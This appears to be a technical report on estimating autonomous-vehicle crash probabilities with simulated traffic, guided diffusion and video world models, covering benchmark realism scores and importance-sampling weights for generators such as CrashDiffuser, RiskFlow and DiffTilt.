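- **Insisting on right of way:** Autoware did not react to a driver who was plainly not going to yield until that driver was in its path, which led to several crashes in roundabouts.
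- **Ignoring other drivers' red lights:** during a left turn on green, Autoware stopped in the intersection for a car on the cross street, because it predicted that the car would drive through a red light. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation.

A developer can fix such faults even if the traffic model is inaccurate, but the estimate of how much they contribute to the crash rate depends on the model's accuracy. The second fault, for example, causes crashes in proportion to how often real drivers refuse to yield.

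### Traffic around a robot car

Michigan's records for 2016–2021 describe almost entirely human drivers among other human drivers. Yan and colleagues warn that people might behave differently around an autonomous vehicle, and that their model may need to change to account for this. Drivers might keep a greater distance from a car with sensors on its roof, or lose patience with a hesitant one and cut in front of it. In the inattention model, a driver is as likely to overlook an autonomous vehicle as any other nearby vehicle.

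In one TeraSim simulation, another vehicle cut in front of a car driven by Autoware, which braked to a complete stop and then moved off very slowly. The driver behind ran into it. The probability of that crash depends on how drivers react when the car ahead stops for longer than a person would, but data on human drivers following each other contain few such moments.

Even if drivers treat the robot car like any other, two traffic models with the same human crash rate can predict very different crash rates for the robot car. Suppose drivers in one model have 1,000 brief lapses per million miles, and one in 1,000 ends in a crash. In the other, they have 10 long lapses per million miles, and one in ten ends in a crash. Both models give one crash per million miles among human drivers. A robot car that reacts quickly enough to escape every brief lapse, but handles long ones no better than a person,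 would have no crashes in the first model and one per million miles in the second. A tester can't tell which model is right from crash totals alone, but could from near-miss data, since the first model has a hundred times as many lapses.

Some crashes would happen only to an autonomous vehicle. The test runs the real driving software, so the faults behind these crashes can appear, but only if the simulated traffic triggers them. The position that jammed Autoware in the roundabout is harmless to a human driver and doesn't appear in crash records, so calibrating the model to those records doesn't ensure that the position occurs at the right frequency. The accuracy of that frequency depends on how well the model reproduces ordinary driving.

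Some harm also happens after an episode ends. In 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged the person about 20 feet. A test that stops at the first impact would count the collision but not the dragging.

### How realistic are simulated drivers?

The best-known benchmark for simulating ordinary driving is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Entrants are given one second of recorded movement and a map, and must produce 32 realistic versions of what all the road users might do next (Waymo, *Sim Agents*). Each version lasts 8 seconds and includes up to 128 road users (*ECoSim*, 2026). The last formal contest was in 2025, but the leaderboards remain open (Waymo, *Challenges*).

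The score compares the simulated futures with what really happened. For a feature such as speed, the scorer sorts the simulated values into 20 bins and finds the share that falls in the same bin as the recorded value. It takes the geometric mean of these shares over road users and moments, then combines the features into a weighted total between 0 and 1. Even a perfect simulator would score less than 1, because drivers in the same situation do different things.

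The leading models are almost level. These scores use the 2025 weights. The figures for SMART-R1 come from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), and the others from Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*:

| Model | Overall | Movement | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLFTSim | 0.7867 | 0.4927 | 0.8129 | 0.9210 |
| TrajTok | 0.7861 | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9231 |
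| SMART-R1 | 0.7855 | 0.4940 | 0.8109 | 0.9194 |
| SMART-tiny, before RLFTSim's extra training | 0.7824 | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9180 |

RLFTSim's extra training used the benchmark score as the reward. Ahmadi and colleagues caution that flaws in the score may be part of the reason results near the top have levelled off.

A high benchmark score is almost no evidence that a simulator's crash rate is accurate. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 0.067 miles in 8 seconds, so at 3 crashes per million miles, about one 8-second period in 5 million contains a crash. In a simulator with ten times too many crashes, about one in 500,000 does. The benchmark includes collisions, but almost no recorded scene contains one, so that part of the score is essentially the simulator's probability of no collision. This would be 0.9999998 for the accurate simulator and 0.999998 for the one with too many crashes.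 The gap between the top two models in the table is more than 300 times larger than this difference.

A traffic model can have a higher realism score than another model and still have a worse collision rate. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a version of SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving, with agents that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725 for the best of the others, but also a worse collision rate. In Ahmadi and colleagues' experiments, training a model specifically to avoid collisions and stay on the road slightly lowered its realism score, from 0.7804 to 0.7786.

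The benchmark also scores only selected road users, mainly those with long enough recordings, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds rates of abnormal events for everything that moves. The benchmark's eight-second simulations are also far shorter than a lap of Mcity, and small errors accumulate as a simulation runs. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* attributes its model's lower score, 0.7145, mainly to collisions and driving off the road, which is consistent with errors building up even within eight seconds.

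SUMO, the simulator TeraSim is built on, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the benchmark, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Liu and colleagues changed some of SUMO's settings and added human error, so the score doesn't apply directly to their traffic. But it suggests that a simulator can match a state's crash total even if its cars move much less realistically than the best learned agents.

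## Can a diffusion model be steered toward crashes and still give a probability?

A steered diffusion model can still give a crash probability if the tester can calculate how much steering changed the probability of each episode. The traffic generators described here don't record this change, and most of them include a step that makes it difficult to calculate. They generate a list of future positions or controls for each road user, which a simulator then plays out against the vehicle under test.

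### How a collision gradient changes each step

To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to recorded trajectories and teach a neural network to remove it. To generate a new trajectory, the sampler takes K denoising steps of the form

xₖ₋₁ = mₖ(xₖ) + √vₖ · εₖ,

where mₖ(xₖ) is a slightly cleaner version of the trajectory, calculated by the network, vₖ is a fixed variance and εₖ is fresh standard normal noise. The last result, x₀, is the finished trajectory.

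To steer the sampler, the tester chooses a danger score S, such as one that rises as two cars get closer. At every step, the sampler uses the network's current prediction of the finished trajectory, x̂₀, and works out which small change to xₖ would raise the score of that prediction. It then moves the step in that direction:

xₖ₋₁ = mₖ(xₖ) + vₖ · β∇S(x̂₀) + √vₖ · εₖ.

The constant β sets the strength of the guidance. In *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) use this kind of shift to control a car's speed, keep it on the road, and make it either avoid or seek a collision.

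Ideally, the guided sampler would draw from the exponentially tilted distribution

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βS(x))/Z, with Z = E_p[exp(βS(x))],

where p is the distribution of the unguided model. Each finished trajectory would then have the weight p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−βS(x)).

Reaching this distribution exactly requires a different gradient. If one adds noise to tilted trajectories, their density at step k is

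pₖ(xₖ) · E[exp(βS(x₀)) | xₖ]/Z,

where the average covers every finished trajectory that could still develop from xₖ. The correct shift follows the gradient of the logarithm of that average. Calculating it would mean finishing the trajectory many times at every step, so practical systems use the score of the single prediction x̂₀ instead.

The score of the network's prediction can differ greatly from the scores of the likely outcomes. Suppose a car whose trajectory is half denoised could end up either just ahead of the vehicle under test or just behind it. The network's prediction is roughly the average of the two paths, which runs through the vehicle under test. The score then indicates a collision, although neither likely outcome has one. With such errors at every step, the finished trajectories no longer follow q, and the simple weight Z · exp(−βS(x)) is wrong.

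### Keeping the most dangerous of 20

Suppose x is a standard normal variable and a crash happens when x exceeds 4. The probability of a crash is 0.0000317, so naive Monte Carlo needs about 950,000 tests to estimate it to within 30% with 90% confidence.

With S(x) = x and β = 4, tilting moves the mean to 4 and leaves the spread unchanged. Z is e⁸, so the weight is exp(8 − 4x). Half of the tests now end in a crash. A crash at x = 4 counts as 0.000335 of a crash, and one at x = 5 counts as only 0.000006. The weighted average is again 0.0000317, and about 136 tests are enough. The usual shortcut is also exact in this special case, because the score is linear and the distribution is normal.

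Now suppose the tester draws 20 samples from the tilted distribution, keeps only the largest, and applies the same weight, exp(8 − 4x). Practically every test ends in a crash, but the estimate converges to about 0.000001, roughly 30 times too low. Keeping the largest sample makes extreme values more common, and these have the smallest weights. The formula doesn't correct for this selection.

The correct density of the largest of 20 samples is 20φ(x − 4)Φ(x − 4)¹⁹, where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal. The tester could fix the bias by dividing the weight by 20Φ(x − 4)¹⁹. But the test would need about 1.6 million episodes, more than naive Monte Carlo, because most of the real probability lies just above 4, and the largest of 20 samples from a distribution centred on 4 is almost never that small.

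### Four generators and their crash figures

Developers of traffic generators use selection and several other steps that affect the likelihood-ratio weights. None of the following four systems reports these weights or a crash probability.

*Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) builds on the kind of traffic model used in STRIVE. A diffusion model generates the traffic model's latent variables, and a collision gradient steers the process. A selection step picks the candidate that best combines danger and physical feasibility.

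*RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the many denoising steps with one. A flow model, a network that turns random noise into a finished sample, produces each vehicle's accelerations and turns in a single pass. An optimiser then adjusts the result 30 times to bring selected vehicles closer to others while keeping them on the road. The system replans every half second.

*CrashDiffuser* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to select whether the attacker should speed up, brake or turn to hit a requested part of the tested vehicle. A guided diffusion model then generates 20 two-second trajectories. The attacker follows the most dangerous one for one second, and the process repeats.

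AdvScene, introduced in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), generates only the starting scene, including each road user's intended destination. Ordinary driving models then control all the road users. Reinforcement learning fine-tunes the part of the diffusion model that places one extra vehicle, and the reward is highest for crashes in which the vehicle under test is at fault.

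| System | Reported crashes | Reported realism | Main obstacle to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided latent diffusion | Attacker hits the tested vehicle in 38.2% of cases (STRIVE: 22.7%) | Attacker off the road in 11.5% (STRIVE: 18.9%) | Noise-free denoising steps, then selection |
| RiskFlow, 5 controlled vehicles | Any two vehicles collide in 46% of scenes | 0.89% of vehicle positions off the road | Optimisation of the finished controls |
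| CrashDiffuser | 50.3% in one attempt, 68.0% in three | Off-road rate 6.1% | Selection of one in 20 at every replanning step |
| AdvScene | Tested vehicle at fault in 0.97% of scenes (0.14% before tuning and conditioning) | Vehicles overlap at the start in 8.9% (also 8.9% before) | Extra condition and discarded scenes, both correctable |

The crash percentages can't be used to rank the systems because they measure different events. They also depend on the driver being tested. CrashDiffuser's three-attempt crash rate is 68% against a simple car-following model but 48% against a learned driving model.

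The realism of CrashDiffuser's paths is also mixed. Their shape is nearly right, but their acceleration and jerk are further from human driving than those of any other method in its comparison. The distance is 1.21, compared with 0.31 for SAFE-SIM, an earlier diffusion method that caused a crash in only 14% of attempts.

### Which steps break the weights

The gradient is the easiest part of the steering to correct for, because it shifts each normal distribution by a known amount. Selection is harder to correct for, and in CrashDiffuser it accounts for most of the increase in crashes. When the tested vehicle replayed its recorded path, the full system caused a crash within three attempts in 64.3% of scenes. The rate was 53.5% without selection and 53.2% without either selection or the gradient.

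RiskFlow's optimiser is a deterministic function of the starting noise. To find the density of its output, the tester would need to know how it stretches or compresses the space of possible controls. A plan has 52 steps with two controls each, so the tester would have to compute the determinant of a 104 × 104 matrix for each controlled vehicle, or of a larger matrix if the vehicles' movements interact. If several noise vectors lead to the same controls, the tester would also have to find them all and add up their contributions to the density. The optimiser might also never produce some ordinary crashes, and reweighting its output could not recover them.

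Importance weights remain valid when the model replans, but the weights of successive plans multiply, as those of altered decisions do in the NADE. With a new plan every half second, a ten-second episode has 20 plans. If they are independent and each has a mean squared weight of 1.5, the mean squared weight for the episode is about 3,300. Much of this variation can come from planned movement that is never carried out. CrashDiffuser plans two seconds ahead and uses only the first second, but a weight calculated from the denoising steps would cover both seconds.

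A developer can still compute importance weights after fine-tuning if they keep the original model. AdvScene is the best suited of the four to this, because it uses 30 random denoising steps whose probabilities can be computed under both the original and the tuned model. Its training also penalises departures from the original, which should help keep the weights similar in size.

The tester would still have to account for two other changes. AdvScene targets scenes in which the vehicle under test has more than 25 metres to travel, so the simplest estimate would apply only to such scenes. The evaluation also discards invalid scenes, such as those where the attacker begins off the road, and the tester would have to treat those scenes the same way under both models.

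Importance sampling would gain little here, because at a fault rate of 0.14%, naive Monte Carlo needs only about 21,000 scenes for a relative half-width of 0.3.

### What the unguided model counts as ordinary

Even perfect weights recover only the unguided model's crash probability, which may be far from that of ordinary traffic. Without guidance, RiskFlow's flow model produces a collision in 49% of scenes. Full guidance lowers this to 46%, and the unguided model collides more often for every number of controlled vehicles that the team tried. The guidance mainly keeps cars on the road. Correctly weighting RiskFlow's crashes would therefore give a probability of about one half per scene.

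Without guidance, the latent diffusion model has a vehicle collision rate of 0.31% over six seconds. At 30 miles per hour and Michigan's average crash rate, the rate should be about 0.000015%. The two statistics may count collisions differently, but that can't account for a factor of 20,000. NeuralNDE also produced too many crashes before its developers added a gate to suppress most of them.

CrashDiffuser trained its unguided model on 441 collisions, generated by an adversarial search on recorded Waymo scenes, so the model doesn't represent ordinary traffic. Comparing the guided and unguided models would show how much guidance adds to a model of attacks. An estimate for ordinary traffic would need a second model, trained on ordinary driving, that could assign a probability to each attack.

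### Weighting the path through the noise

If every denoising step is random, the tester can calculate a weight without knowing the density of the finished trajectory. Let dₖ be the shift that guidance adds at step k, measured in standard deviations. The ratio of the unguided to the guided probability of that step is exp(−dₖ·εₖ − |dₖ|²/2), and the weight of the whole path is the product:

w = exp(−Σₖ (dₖ·εₖ + |dₖ|²/2)).

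With one step and a shift of 4, x equals 4 + ε, and the formula gives exp(8 − 4x), the same weight as in the one-dimensional example. The formula corrects for whatever shift the sampler made, so the guidance doesn't have to be ideal.

Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that these weights need no extra runs of the network, because the sampler has already calculated every shift and drawn every εₖ. The calculation works for simple samplers in which guidance changes the average of a step but not its spread. It fails for more elaborate samplers that run the network again at a noisy intermediate point, and for noise-free samplers such as the one in the 2025 latent diffusion model. In a noise-free sampler, the guided and unguided steps each lead to a single point, and when those points differ, the two steps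 have no useful probability ratio.

Weighting samples by their paths through the noise can increase the variance of the estimate. Many paths can lead to nearly the same trajectory, and they have different weights. Their average is the trajectory's true weight p(x)/q(x), so path weights vary at least as much as the true weights.

CrashDiffuser generates each plan of 40 numbers in 100 denoising steps, so each plan takes 4,000 random draws. If guidance shifted each draw by 0.05 standard deviations without affecting whether a crash occurs, the mean squared weight would grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With shifts of 0.01 standard deviations, the factor would be about 1.5. Guidance strong enough to cause a crash in most attempts may therefore be too strong for a precise probability estimate.

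### Resampling during denoising

Sequential Monte Carlo limits this growth by denoising many trajectories together and copying the promising ones along the way. Subedi and colleagues call their version DireSMC:

1. Start N trajectories from pure noise, each with a weight of 1.
2. Take a guided step, and multiply each weight by the step's probability ratio and by the growth in exp(r), where r is the current danger reward.
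3. If the effective sample size falls below a set share of N, draw N new copies in proportion to the weights and give every copy the average weight.
4. Make small random changes to the copies so that they don't remain identical.
5. At the end, multiply each weight by exp(−r) to undo the final reward, and average the weights of the trajectories in which the event occurred, counting the others as zero.

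Suppose four trajectories have weights of 1.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The first receives 2.4 copies on average, the second 1.2 and the other two 0.2 each. Every copy then has a weight of 0.5, so the total weight is still 2. Keeping the best of 20 candidates also discards weak ones, but it doesn't preserve the total weight.

*Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026) derives its weights from the same ratio of guided and unguided steps, but it rescales them within each batch and makes them uniform after resampling. This is enough to choose good samples, but it discards the total needed to calculate a probability.

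Subedi and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased for any reward and any number of trajectories, relative to the diffusion model's own distribution. The proof requires the random changes in part 4 to preserve the current target distribution exactly, but their method for making these changes is approximate.

They also bound the variance for the case without resampling. If the final reward selects exactly the event of interest, the squared relative error is

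(1/N) · χ²(P* ‖ Q),

where P* is the distribution of unguided paths that end in the event, Q is the distribution of guided paths, and χ² measures how far apart they are. Without any guidance, this is the naive Monte Carlo error. With ideal guidance, almost nothing remains. The rarity of the event doesn't appear in the formula, but rarer events are usually harder to steer toward accurately.

In experiments on a toy problem and a climate model, the method accurately estimated probabilities between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵. For combined heat and drought in the Pacific Northwest, it was 9 to 1,413 times faster than naive Monte Carlo, after accounting for its extra computation.

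Traffic would be harder than climate because a climate model generates the whole event, while a crash also depends on how the vehicle under test responds. The proof allows any reward, so a surrogate of the vehicle could guide the denoising, and only finished trajectories would have to run against the real driving software. But an episode with 20 plans would also need resampling between plans, so the tester would have to copy the simulator and the driving software mid-drive. As in multilevel splitting, resampling can also eliminate a kind of crash that the surrogate doesn't predict.

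### Calculating the density of a finished sample

The remaining route is to calculate p(x) and q(x) for the finished sample. Every diffusion model has a noise-free counterpart, called the probability-flow equation, that carries random noise to a sample along a smooth path. The density changes along the path as the flow spreads out or contracts, so

ln p(x₀) = ln p(x_T) + ∫ ∇·v dt,

where x_T is the noise that corresponds to the sample, v is the velocity of the flow and ∇·v is the rate at which it spreads out.

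*Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to estimate the probability of tropical cyclones at a chosen location. The method generates a cyclone with guidance, traces it back to noise once with the guided model and once with the unguided one, and uses the ratio of the two densities as the weight. This gave a smaller standard error than naive Monte Carlo with the same model. The paper describes the results as early but encouraging.

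The method takes a lot of computation because each sample needs two extra passes of 56 steps, and every step needs derivatives of the network as well as its output. The team estimates ∇·v from a few random probes, which adds noise to ln w, the logarithm of the weight. Taking the exponential turns this noise into bias. If the error in ln w is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the average weight is too high by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65.

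Normalising flows, the networks that neural bridge sampling uses to connect its stages, avoid this error because they are designed so that the density can be computed exactly. A traffic generator built as a flow could give a weight for each plan directly, but every layer would have to be invertible. Even an exact density is only the one the model assigns, which may not match real traffic. Manshausen and colleagues note that generative models can assign higher densities to data from an unfamiliar source than to their own training data.

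### Does DiffTilt perform exact importance sampling?

In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (July 2026), Khandait, Biswas and colleagues state that diffusion guidance can be interpreted exactly as importance sampling. Their diffusion model learns system inputs, such as throttle and brake signals, together with the resulting behavior. A neural network learns to score how close each pair of inputs and behavior comes to a failure.

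The exact result concerns the ideal tilted distribution. If F is the set of failures, the probability of a failure after tilting is

p_β(F) = E_p[I_F · exp(βS)]/E_p[exp(βS)],

where I_F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This follows directly from the definition of tilting. It gives the failure rate in the test, whereas a crash-rate estimate needs the reverse calculation:

p(F) = Z · E_q[I_F · exp(−βS)].

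Khandait and colleagues don't carry out that step, which would require an estimate of Z.

Their main theorem says that tilting makes failures more common if failures tend to have higher scores than other episodes. The proof is short. Let M be the average of exp(βS) over failures divided by its average over all other episodes. If failures tend to score higher, M is at least 1, and

p_β(F) = p(F)·M/(p(F)·M + 1 − p(F)),

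which is then at least p(F). A test failure rate of about 1% could therefore mean a failure probability of 0.00001 with M = 1,000, or 0.0000001 with M = 100,000.

The paper has a stronger corollary, that enough tilting makes every sample a failure. This is true only if every failure scores higher than every safe episode. An earlier proposition states this condition correctly, but the printed corollary compares only the lowest score in each group, which isn't enough. If half of the safe episodes score zero and the other half have the same spread of positive scores as the failures, tilting can at most roughly double a small failure probability.

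The implemented algorithm departs further from the theory. It uses the approximate gradient from the predicted sample to generate several candidates, then picks one with probability proportional to exp(βS). If the guidance were accurate, the candidates would already follow the tilted distribution, and this selection step would tilt them a second time. With many candidates, the result would approach a distribution proportional to p(x) · exp(2βS(x)), which in the one-dimensional example moves the mean to 8 instead of 4.

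The experiments measure how many simulations DiffTilt needs to find a first failure, over ten runs per task. In one task, five cars drove in a line, and a failure meant that two neighbouring cars came too close. DiffTilt found a failure in every run, after 10 to 18 simulations on average, while a leading search method called FReaK needed 110. These counts leave out the 4,000 examples used to train the diffusion model. On a car's automatic transmission, DiffTilt never found a failure for three of the ten requirements, whereas FReaK found one for all ten. In the tractor-trailer task, a "failure" was a successful manoeuvre into a parking space or another target position.

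DiffTilt is therefore a falsification method, and it can be efficient. It was trained on random signals, so even with correct weights it would give only the probability of failure under random throttle and braking. Khandait and colleagues also warn that strong tilting can magnify the model's errors by moving samples into regions where the model is least accurate.

### What a check in traffic would cost

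No guided traffic model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have produced a crash probability that its developers checked against naive Monte Carlo. Some newer systems make such a check harder. In *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) save time by using a few denoising steps, optionally with a noise-free sampler. They then use gradients to edit the finished plan. Neither stage provides a simple likelihood ratio to record.

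A first check could use a fairly common event. RiskFlow takes 48.6 seconds per scene on one graphics processor, including its guidance. At that speed, the 30,000 ordinary scenes needed to measure a probability of 1 in 1,000 would take 17 days. Measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 would take more than four and a half years, or about 17 days on a hundred processors.

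## What changes when a world model generates the camera images too?

Generating the camera images lets a test find crashes caused by poor perception, but it makes the probability of each episode much harder to calculate. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene changes after an action. Many recent ones generate a car's camera images, and sometimes its lidar data, whereas the generators in the previous section produced only the movements of road users.

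### Software that drives from images

Much driving software plans from an object list, which gives the type, position and speed of each road user. Autoware works this way, so the Michigan tests could bypass perception. End-to-end software is a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving actions, so it can't take an object list as input and can't run without images. *X-World* (2026), which presents a multi-camera video generator, describes the input to such software as a stream of images rather than a compact set of variables.

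Images matter for other software too, because tests on object lists leave out perception failures, such as missing a pedestrian who stands in glare.

机器之心's *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes the closed loop in Apollo World, a world model from the robotaxi operator Baidu:

1. The model generates camera images and lidar points for the current moment.
2. The driving software reads them and chooses how to steer, accelerate or brake.
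3. The model combines these controls with the current scene and predicts how the vehicles and pedestrians will move.
4. It generates the next images, and the loop repeats.

A recorded drive can't respond in this way, and its cameras recorded the road only from positions the car reached. Some simulators fill in the missing views from a 3D reconstruction of the scene, but Waymo (2026) reports that purely reconstructed scenes break down visually when the new route differs too much from the recorded one.

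### What Waymo and Baidu claim

The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, generates camera and lidar data. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can use a text prompt to change the weather or create a whole scene, edit the layout to move other road users or change the traffic signals, and choose a driving action to see what would have happened if the car had driven differently.

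Waymo claims that the model can simulate "exceedingly rare events", including some its fleet has never observed, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant. It presents the model as a way to prepare its software for rare situations and as a more rigorous safety benchmark. But the announcement gives no frequency for any of these events and no probability of a crash. Elephants, for example, are so rare on American roads that they contribute almost nothing to a crash rate, although simulating one does test perception.

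Baidu unveiled Apollo World on 3 November 2026 and already uses it to test its Apollo Go robotaxis. Liang Wang, a chief architect at Baidu, called it "an examiner of autonomous-driving safety" (Lucia, 2026, *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*). *Baidu Unveils Apollo World* (Sia, 2026) reports that the system can recreate high-risk situations from Baidu's operations and generate ones that its cars have not yet met on the road. Engineers can also make the traffic denser or the other drivers more aggressive.

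Baidu proposes five criteria for a world model: causality, interactivity, physical accuracy, persistence over long runs and real-time speed. None requires events to occur at the same rate as on real roads, and the reports of the launch give no event frequencies.

Baidu's mileage figures show why frequencies would be useful. According to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4* (2026), Baidu drives each new version of its software more than 700,000 km with a safety operator and releases it to passengers only if no dangerous situation occurs. By the rule of three, driving that distance without a crash rules out a crash rate worse than about one per 230,000 km. Human drivers in the United States have about one police-reported crash per 850,000 km, so the road test alone can't show that a version is as safe as a human driver.

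Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 km a day, so it could cover the same distance in a week. Suppose its traffic were perfectly realistic and the software crashed as often as American drivers do. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 30 crashes to reach a relative half-width of 0.3, and simulating that many would take 25 million km, or about 250 days. Reaching the same precision for deaths would take about 120 years. Importance sampling could shorten this, but only if Baidu knew how often the events it generates happen in ordinary driving.

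### Steering toward a collision

*StressDream* (2026) presents a method for steering video world models toward an event described in text. The method produced the requested event more effectively than generating several random videos and keeping the best match. It is also designed to keep the videos plausible, but the driving experiments use video quality as a stand-in for plausibility. A sharp, consistent video of an extremely unlikely event could therefore score well.

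Text gives little control over exactly where and when another car moves, so other systems choose the movements explicitly. Two of them, CounterScene and CrashDojo, call their traffic generators world models, but these generators produce trajectories, not camera images.

Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, published in March, start from a safe scene and look for the road user whose behavior keeps it safe. Where two paths cross, the danger score is

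relative speed / (difference in arrival time + 0.5).

A car scores 5 if its relative speed is 10 metres per second and it would reach the crossing 1.5 seconds after the vehicle under test. With a gap of 4.5 seconds, it would score 2. The system picks the road user with the highest priority and score, and guides a diffusion model so that this road user and the vehicle under test reach the crossing at the same time. All other road users respond as the traffic model predicts.

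CounterScene runs in closed loop. In longer simulations on nuScenes, its collision rate was 22.7%, compared with 12.3% for the strongest earlier method, and its trajectories were more realistic. CounterScene and the NADE both alter one road user at a time, but CounterScene pushes the gap in arrival times toward zero in every run and does not record how often a real driver would do the same.

*CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, addresses how an attacker can respond to the vehicle under test without changing its intended manoeuvre. If the vehicle under test brakes early, an attacker on a fixed path misses it, but one that replans freely may turn a cut-in into another manoeuvre. CrashDojo therefore uses the road layout and accident statistics to choose the attacker, the manoeuvre and its timing before the episode starts. During the episode, it adjusts the attacker's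 path every half second but keeps the manoeuvre.

The team tested five planners in closed loop on 100 scenes from nuScenes and 100 from nuPlan, another collection of recorded driving. CrashDojo's attackers hit the vehicle under test at least as often as SAFE-SIM's in three of four groups, and they hit fewer bystanders and left the road less often in all four. But CrashDojo always picks the top-ranked combination of attacker and manoeuvre. To estimate a crash rate, a tester would have to draw combinations at random with known probabilities and know how often each occurs in ordinary traffic.

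*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) produces camera images. It reconstructs a recorded nuScenes scene in 3D and picks a point on the car's future path. It then plans a route that brings another vehicle to that point at the same moment as the car, renders the cameras' views and uses a diffusion model to repair flaws in the images. Each scene comes with a path that avoids the collision, so a developer can use the scene for training.

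The generated scenes themselves are scripted and don't respond to the driving software. The team used 100 of them to train two end-to-end planners, then tested the planners in closed loop on NeuroNCAP, an independent benchmark that puts the car on a collision course in reconstructed scenes. These are the percentages of runs with a collision:

| Planner | Frontal | Stationary obstacle | Side | Overall |
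|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, before training | 90.2 | 33.1 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| UniAD, after | 94.0 | 23.1 | 78.4 | 65.2 |
| SparseDrive, before training | 69.0 | 56.3 | 32.8 | 52.7 |
| SparseDrive, after | 50.6 | 19.7 | 14.4 | 28.2 |

SparseDrive improved on every type of collision, while UniAD hardly improved overall. Yet UniAD's collision rate three seconds ahead had fallen from 9.6% to 3.6% when the team compared its planned paths with the other road users' positions in new scripted scenes. A planner can do much better in a scripted test without becoming much safer in closed loop. The percentages in the table apply only to cars already on a collision course.

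### Why a generated video has no usable probability

To weight a video, the tester would need its probability under ordinary conditions and under the steered model. A clip of 25 colour frames at 512 × 320 pixels contains about 12 million numbers, compared with 40 in one of CrashDiffuser's plans. Most of the clip's numbers encode things like clouds, leaves and paint, which have little to do with the crash.

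Some video generators produce a sequence of discrete tokens, which are small units of image, and can assign an exact probability to each one. But the video's weight is a product of thousands of probability ratios, so small changes to each ratio can make the weight far too variable. Altering driving decisions or denoising steps causes the same problem.

Prompts create a separate problem. Suppose a tester requests "furniture falls from the truck ahead" 1,000 times, and the vehicle under test crashes in 30 of the videos. At best, the result is a crash probability of 3% given that furniture falls:

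crashes per mile from falling furniture = frequency of falling furniture per mile × 0.03.

If furniture falls in front of a car once in a million miles and 3% of those falls lead to a crash, the crash rate is 0.03 per million miles. If it falls once in 100,000 miles, the rate is ten times higher. The video model doesn't provide the frequency of falls, so the tester has to get it from road data.

Knowing how often a prompted event happens on real roads may not be enough, because the generated events may differ from the real ones. For example, generated furniture might always fall 20 metres ahead of the car, while on real roads the distance varies. Prompts can also overlap. If the tester adds the crash rates for "heavy rain" and "a car cuts in", a crash that involves both counts twice. The tester could avoid this by dividing all driving into non-overlapping categories with known frequencies,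 but would then be specifying the traffic instead of relying on prompts.

### Weighting the traffic and rendering the images

A more practical approach is to choose the traffic with a model that has known probabilities, and use the video generator only to draw it. An episode then works like this:

1. The tester draws the background agents' actions from a dangerous proposal distribution, as in the NADE, and records the likelihood-ratio weight.
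2. The renderer turns the positions of all road users into camera images.
3. The driving software responds to the images, and the simulator updates the traffic.
4. If the vehicle crashes, the crash counts with the recorded weight.

Let s be the state of the traffic, u the background agents' actions, v the images, and R(v | s) the probability that the renderer produces those images. The same renderer serves both ordinary traffic and the dangerous test, so R cancels:

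w = ∏ₖ [P(u(k) | s(k)) · R(v(k) | s(k))] / [q(u(k) | s(k)) · R(v(k) | s(k))] = ∏ₖ P(u(k) | s(k)) / q(u(k) | s(k)).

The tester doesn't have to calculate the probability of a video, because it cancels out of the importance weight, but only if the traffic model alone controls how other cars move. If a world model also controls their movements, as Apollo World does, the tester needs the probabilities of those movements as well.

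In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues similarly weighted the traffic variables while the tested vehicles drove using simulated lidar or camera data. No one appears to have published such an estimate with a learned world model as the renderer. *X-World* and the Waymo World Model both accept instructions about road layout and other road users, which is the kind of input this method needs.

Importance sampling would save more time here than in simpler simulations because generating images is slow. CriticalScenes takes about 155 seconds to render and repair one short scene. At that speed, the 3 million episodes that naive Monte Carlo needed in the earlier cut-in example would take almost 15 years, while the 570 importance-sampled episodes would take about a day.

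### When rendering changes the failure rate

The weights correct for the dangerous traffic but not for flaws in the images. Let f(x) be the probability of a crash in traffic episode x with real camera images, and g(x) the probability with rendered ones. The estimate converges to Σ p(x)g(x), so its error is

Σ p(x) · [g(x) − f(x)].

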